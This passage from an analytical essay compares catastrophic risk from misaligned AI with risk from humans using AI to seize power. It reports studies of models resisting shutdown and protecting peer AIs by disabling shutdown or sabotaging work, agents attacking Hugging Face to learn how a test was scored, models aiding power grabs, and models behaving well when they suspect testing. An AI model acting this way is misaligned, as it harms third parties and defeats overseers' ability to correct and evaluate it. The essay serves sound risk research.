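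One reader replied that this was still instrumental convergence, because an AI that resists shutdown in order to finish its maths is in the same position as Omohundro's chess robot. One of the researchers agreed that the models had this narrow reason to resist, but said the test gave little evidence of a general wish to survive. He argued that if an AI's goal comes from its prompt, people can also use the prompt to limit that goal. He was more afraid of an AI with a lasting goal of its own, which might ignore such limits.

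The reader didn't find this distinction so important, because an AI could work out in each new task that staying switched on would help. People would also have to forbid each harmful shortcut before an AI thought of it. So their disagreement is mostly about how well plain instructions will control more capable AIs, and a test in which the instructions worked on three models can't settle that.

Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The models in the maths test would have done no serious harm by carrying on. He argues that their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would interfere with many goals it might have. This argument doesn't apply to an AI whose only goal is to run calculations.

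Models sometimes also protect other AIs without being asked to. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all the models they tested acted to save another AI from shutdown, at rates of up to 99%. Some disabled the shutdown process, and others introduced errors into their work. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team had found that models hardly ever used sabotage to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, one of Potter's co-authors, said that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis.

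*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports a replication that replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested were no more protective of the AI than of the human, so they may be reluctant to harm any colleague rather than loyal to other AIs. This behavior shows that models can put an aim of their own ahead of their instructions, though they weren't seeking power as a means to an assigned goal.

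### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case outside a simulation came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning, and they published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

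Many of the agents had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

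This was instrumental behaviour on a much larger scale than taking another team's credits. Access to Hugging Face's computers was useful to the agents because it might help them pass a test, and the investigation describes no attempt to gain lasting control over people. An AI seeking control would have had reason to value the access for later use. The agents' activity against Hugging Face fell sharply within about a day, partly because they had learned little about the scoring and partly because many had stopped running.

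The agents weren't simply protecting themselves either. Some risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others.

The low rates in office tasks would have been a poor guide to what happened in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. Their decisions were not independent, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and they could recruit one another. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might also help explain why so many joined.

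Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI to analyse the records, and warn that the AI was often unreliable. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### When people ask for help in taking power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help in changing who has power. Some requests would give the user power without taking it from anyone, some would weaken another party with no gain to the user, and some were power grabs, which would transfer power from another party to the user.

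The models refused 3.1% of the requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of the requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of the power grabs. They refused 13.8% of power grabs when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Even then, they gave at least some help more than half the time.

These figures don't measure how often the models would help with a coup, because a power grab in this sense can be as ordinary as seeking a promotion that displaces one's boss, and helping with that may be reasonable. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers.

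Refusals rose slightly with the user's existing power when the researchers pooled all the power-related requests, but the user's power made no detectable difference to refusals of power grabs. This is a weakness if the aim is to prevent a human takeover, because a head of state who asks for more power is much more likely to get it than a newcomer.

When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. Current models therefore seem less willing to help an unknown AI gain power than to help a person do so. But the Hugging Face agents readily helped one another, so this reluctance may not extend to an AI's own copies.

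In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios involving openly sinister political requests, including mass surveillance and the persecution of a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

The differences almost disappeared when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose obvious. All five models nearly always complied. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what it was for. In one exception, Claude refused to improve a program for identifying political dissidents.

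Unlike Kapp's civil servants, these models mostly did the routine work they were given. If Hall's result holds, a would-be ruler might get further by asking for many small repairs than by asking for a dictatorship. But Hall used AI to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human judgments.

Refusing more often wouldn't solve the problem. The philosopher Seth Lazar and colleagues (2026) found that models refuse to help people break rules regardless of whether the rules are defensible, even when an illegitimate authority has imposed them. Such models could refuse to help a dissident get around a dictator's censorship, and so make the dictatorship harder to resist.

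### Who can change the rules

Developers publish rules for their models in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. Such rules affect what a model does only to the extent that training makes the model follow them. Hall thinks today's models often violate their developers' stated policies.

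How much the rules restrain people depends on what those people control:

| | What they can change | Evidence about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary users** | Their own messages | The best models refuse direct requests for repression, but rarely refuse routine work on repressive software. |
| **Businesses that build products on a model** | The standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message | One authoritarian instruction greatly increased authoritarian answers in most models. |
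| **The developer** | The model's training, and the rules themselves | Tests of the public model can't show what the developer could make it do. |

The evidence about businesses comes from *AuAu* (2026), in which only two of 17 models resisted a simple instruction of this kind. The business didn't need to retrain the model or understand how it worked.

Developers have much more control over a model than users do. They can revise its rules, retrain it, or run a version without the safeguards that users face. They often have good reasons. For example, OpenAI switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's protections against misuse to measure its hacking skills in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. But a chief executive with the same access could do this for a worse reason. Hall points out that the leader of an AI company who could change a model at will might gain tremendous power, and that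 no test of the public version would reveal this. The same leader could also plant the secret loyalties that Forethought describes.

A refusal built into a model therefore protects people from the model's users more than from its owners, because an owner can remove the refusal. People also have to rely on engineers, directors and courts to stop an owner from doing that.

A government could also press for changes. After Amodei ruled out the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the US military's decisions. Hall sets out a serious argument for the government's side, that voters can choose and replace their government but don't choose the companies that would overrule it. If a company decides what its AI refuses to do, its executives can check the government but may face few checks themselves.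 But if the government decides, a president planning a coup could demand an AI that never refuses.

### What the tests can say about stronger AI

None of today's models attempted a takeover in these tests, but they had almost no chance of success, so the result isn't very informative by Carlsmith's reasoning about when a takeover is worth attempting. The office tasks give some support to this reasoning, because agents broke the rules more often when the permitted route was useless. A much stronger AI would find more shortcuts and be more likely to succeed with them. But the tests don't show how its reluctance to cause harm would change as the possible harm grew from a misplaced budget to the disempowerment of everyone.

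Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but even a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that took a shortcut in one of every 10,000 tasks would have about a 98% chance of the same result. If it did a million such tasks a day, it would take about 100 shortcuts daily. Most would probably be minor, but a single one could matter a great deal if the AI controlled weapons.

A stronger AI might also be better at recognising tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in which a model clearly showed that it suspected a test, but they couldn't count unexpressed suspicions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review of research on AI scheming, notes that researchers often measure power-seeking by whether a model evades human control or beats people by illegitimate means. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to be watching would pass such a test.

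Greater ability could make AI safer in one respect. Hall thinks developers could train models to identify the purpose of the software they work on, and a more capable model should be better at recognizing when a routine repair will help someone track dissidents. It might then refuse a user's request for the repair. But its developer could retrain it until it complied, and would then have a more capable model to help with such work.

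## How the ranking depends on the assumptions

Tests of today's models and the record of past presidents don't provide reliable estimates of either danger. Hypothetical numbers are still useful because they show which assumptions determine the ranking.

### A worked example

The chance of a catastrophe from either source is the chance that someone or something attempts a takeover, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds and by the share of successes that end in catastrophe. The critics' case about ordinary ambition mostly concerns the chance of an attempt, while the hope that a human ruler would do less harm concerns the share of successes that end in catastrophe.

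Every number in this example is invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the most capable AI is misaligned, a 50% chance that a misaligned AI tries to take over, and a 30% chance that it succeeds. If 80% of successes are catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe is:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024, or 2.4%

The other 20% of successes allow for cases like the one Bales mentions, in which an AI disempowers people only for a time.

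The calculation for people has to allow for many separate actors. Suppose 50 people, such as heads of state and the executives of AI companies, are well placed to seize control with an obedient AI. Each has a 10% chance of trying, and 2% of attempts succeed, so each has a 0.2% chance of taking over. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.02)⁵⁰ = 0.095, or 9.5%

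They can only do this if the AI obeys them, which it does 80% of the time in this example. That reduces the chance to 7.6%.

A human takeover is then about two and a half times as likely as an AI takeover, which has a 3% chance. But if only 10% of human takeovers are catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe from people is 0.8%, a third of the chance from AI. If half are catastrophic, the chance from people is 3.8%, which is higher than the chance from AI. The two chances are equal when about 31% of human takeovers are catastrophic.

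Catastrophe here includes permanent disempowerment, so that share depends more on how long a ruler's control lasts than on how kind he is. Someone who expects death or a foreign army to end the ruler's control might choose 10%, while someone who thinks an AI could keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after his death might choose 70%.

Herd's guess of 1% to 10% covers only horrible outcomes. Anyone who used it here would also have to count only the AI takeovers with horrible outcomes, because some AI takeovers might leave people comfortable too.

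### Fifty chances or one

The example treats each person's success as independent of the others', which makes a large difference to the ranking. If success instead depended entirely on whether AI had become strong enough to defeat an army, either all 50 people could succeed or none could. At least one of them would almost certainly try, so if there were a 2% chance of AI being that strong, the chance of a human takeover would be about 2%, or 1.6% after allowing for an AI that doesn't obey. Misaligned AI would then be the greater danger even if every human takeover were catastrophic.

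The truth is probably somewhere in between, because ambitious people in different countries might use similar AI but would face different armies, courts and rivals.

The assumption that an AI would have a 30% chance of success and a person only 2% also needs defending, because Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI strong enough to take over could presumably do so for its owner. The lower figure might still be right if most people would try too early or would control only part of the system. But if 8% of human attempts succeeded, the chance of a catastrophe from people would be about 2.6% even if only 10% of human takeovers counted as catastrophic, and the ranking would change.

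The chance of misalignment affects both calculations, in opposite directions. If better training cut it from 20% to 5%, the danger from AI would fall to 0.6% while the danger from people rose slightly, from 0.8% to 0.9%. People would then be the greater danger, but this change in the ranking would be a sign of progress, because the combined risk would have fallen from about 3.2% to 1.5%.

### When rivals block one another

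If several people have equally capable AI, they may stop one another from taking over. If this halves the success rate of human attempts, from 2% to 1%, the chance of a human takeover falls to 3.9%. People are then the greater danger only if more than 61% of human takeovers are catastrophic.

Rivals might also stop a misaligned AI. If they halved its chance of success too, the threshold would go back to 31%. Rivalry therefore changes the ranking only if it blocks one source more than the other. It might well block people more. Two presidents who each want to rule the world can't both do so, but copies of one misaligned AI might want the same thing and help one another, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

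But rivalry also gives people a reason to strike first. If fear of a rival doubled the share who would try, from 10% to 20%, it would cancel the benefit of halving their success rate.

| Change to the example | Danger from AI | Danger from people if 10% of their takeovers are catastrophic | Danger from people if 50% are | Share at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.4% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 31% |
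| **All human attempts succeed or fail together** | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% | Never equal |
| **The chance of misalignment is 5%** | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 7% |
| **Rivals halve people's success rate** | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 61% |
| **Rivals halve both success rates** | 1.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 31% |

### When only extinction counts

The result is quite different if a takeover counts as a catastrophe only when everyone dies. If 20% of successful AI takeovers cause extinction, as MacAskill's more hopeful guess implies, the extinction risk from AI in the example is 0.6%. The share is probably lower for human takeovers, because rulers usually want living subjects. If it is 1%, the extinction risk from people is less than 0.1%.

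*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, which is a reason to keep both shares low. People live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Anything that destroyed the world's institutions would need another way to kill the survivors. A misaligned AI in lasting control might have one, for example if its factories made the planet uninhabitable, whereas a human ruler would need the planet to stay habitable.

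Ambitious people could also cause extinction without successfully taking over. If 50 people each have a 10% chance of attempting a takeover, we should expect about five attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, perhaps through an engineered pathogen that spread further than the plotters intended, this would add about 0.4%. The danger from people would then be almost as large as the danger from AI, and most of it would come from recklessness. People who want to kill everyone would need a separate calculation, because they don't have to take control of anything.

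### What researchers worry about

AI Impacts regularly surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about both dangers. Its newest results, published in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from answers given in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, between 69% and 72% of the researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about each of three things: authoritarian control of populations, dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, and growing inequality. For a powerful AI with badly set goals, 46% were that concerned.

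Concern about authoritarian control was already high in the 2023 edition, at 73% according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. TIME's *Katja Grace* reports that researchers in that edition considered whether "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population" within the next 30 years. This could happen without anyone seizing power, since an existing dictator could buy better surveillance software. Many researchers may worry more about this than about misaligned AI because it seems almost certain and misaligned AI seems unlikely, even if they think misaligned AI would be much worse.

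The top of the list shows the same problem. In the newest edition, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, a larger share than for engineered viruses. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a critic of the previous edition complained that the researchers' worries were "in all the wrong places". This criticism is harsh if the researchers were thinking about what is likely to happen, but it is a good reason not to treat their concern as a measure of catastrophic risk.

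Researchers also tend to mention human misuse when they can name any concern. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists malicious use as the most common answer, at 10.6%. Portfolio cites a survey of this kind in which the figure for existential risk was only 3%. But RAI UK's category covers harm by criminals and members of the public, so it may not include a president who uses AI to stay in power forever.

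A much smaller survey, which MacAskill conducted at the Existential Security Summit in February, compared the two dangers more directly. Asked to rank areas of work, respondents put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Only 16 people replied, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to reply were probably not typical of the participants.

The question was also about where one more highly capable person should work. MacAskill estimates that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on extreme concentration of human power. Participants who believed this could have considered misaligned AI the greater danger and still assigned the extra person to concentration of power because it is more neglected.

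### Probabilities that measure different things

The best-known number from AI Impacts' surveys is the median researcher's estimate of the chance that future advances in AI would cause extinction or something similar. It was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the newest edition, in which the average was 18.3%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four different ways and got similar answers.

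The consistency is reassuring about the wording, but it doesn't show who the researchers thought would be to blame. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One researcher might have counted a permanent human dictatorship, because almost everyone would lose their say. Another might have excluded it, as Bales's definition of disenfranchisement would, because the species would still be under human influence. Dividing the 10% between the two dangers would require asking the researchers again.

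Portfolio reports that about 10% of those invited to the survey replied, and that it probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at such conferences. When researchers put the same question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, the same as in the survey. This isn't an independent check, because the models' answers may repeat published surveys.

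Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to a direct comparison. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, first if organisations took no additional measures against AI's risks and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts:

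| Risk | No additional measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21% | 12% |
| **Power centralisation** | 18% | 11% |
| **Misalignment** | About 17% | 9% |

Power centralisation scores slightly higher than misalignment, but the difference is too small to rank them. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation alone runs from about 12% to 25%. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the two figures come from partly different groups of experts.

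The categories also don't match the two sources of danger exactly. Power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of wealth, which is serious but needn't give anyone total control. Dangerous capabilities, the category with the highest figure in the table, could cause harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or malfunction, so part of that figure applies to each source.

The threshold for catastrophe in this study is also far below extinction or permanent disempowerment. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or great damage to something like democracy would each qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01%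 to 0.35% by 2030. Those estimates may differ from this study's partly because of who took part, but the definition clearly matters a great deal.

Nobody appears to have published a probability for an AI-enabled coup. Carlsmith estimated the risk from misaligned AI, but there is no obvious equivalent for human power-seeking, and such an estimate would be just as subjective as his.

The closest published estimate of the chance of a human takeover may be in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Such a slide could happen through a series of unfair elections, with little help from AI, and later governments could reverse it, so it would be a mistake to use 25% as the chance of a human takeover. The figure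 is still evidence that experts take the danger to democracy seriously.

Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates of the probability of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% for the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought a slowdown very likely, his overall estimate could match Hubinger's.

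Some warnings combine the two dangers. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which includes failures of the AI and harm caused by people, organisations and states. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. He gives no number, and either event could begin with a person or an AI.

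A survey could avoid many of these problems by asking the same people how likely it is that a small group of humans will permanently take away nearly everyone's say by a given date, and how likely it is that an AI will do so by the same date. It would also help to ask separately how likely each takeover is and whether it would last, since people who agree on how likely a takeover is may disagree about whether it would last.
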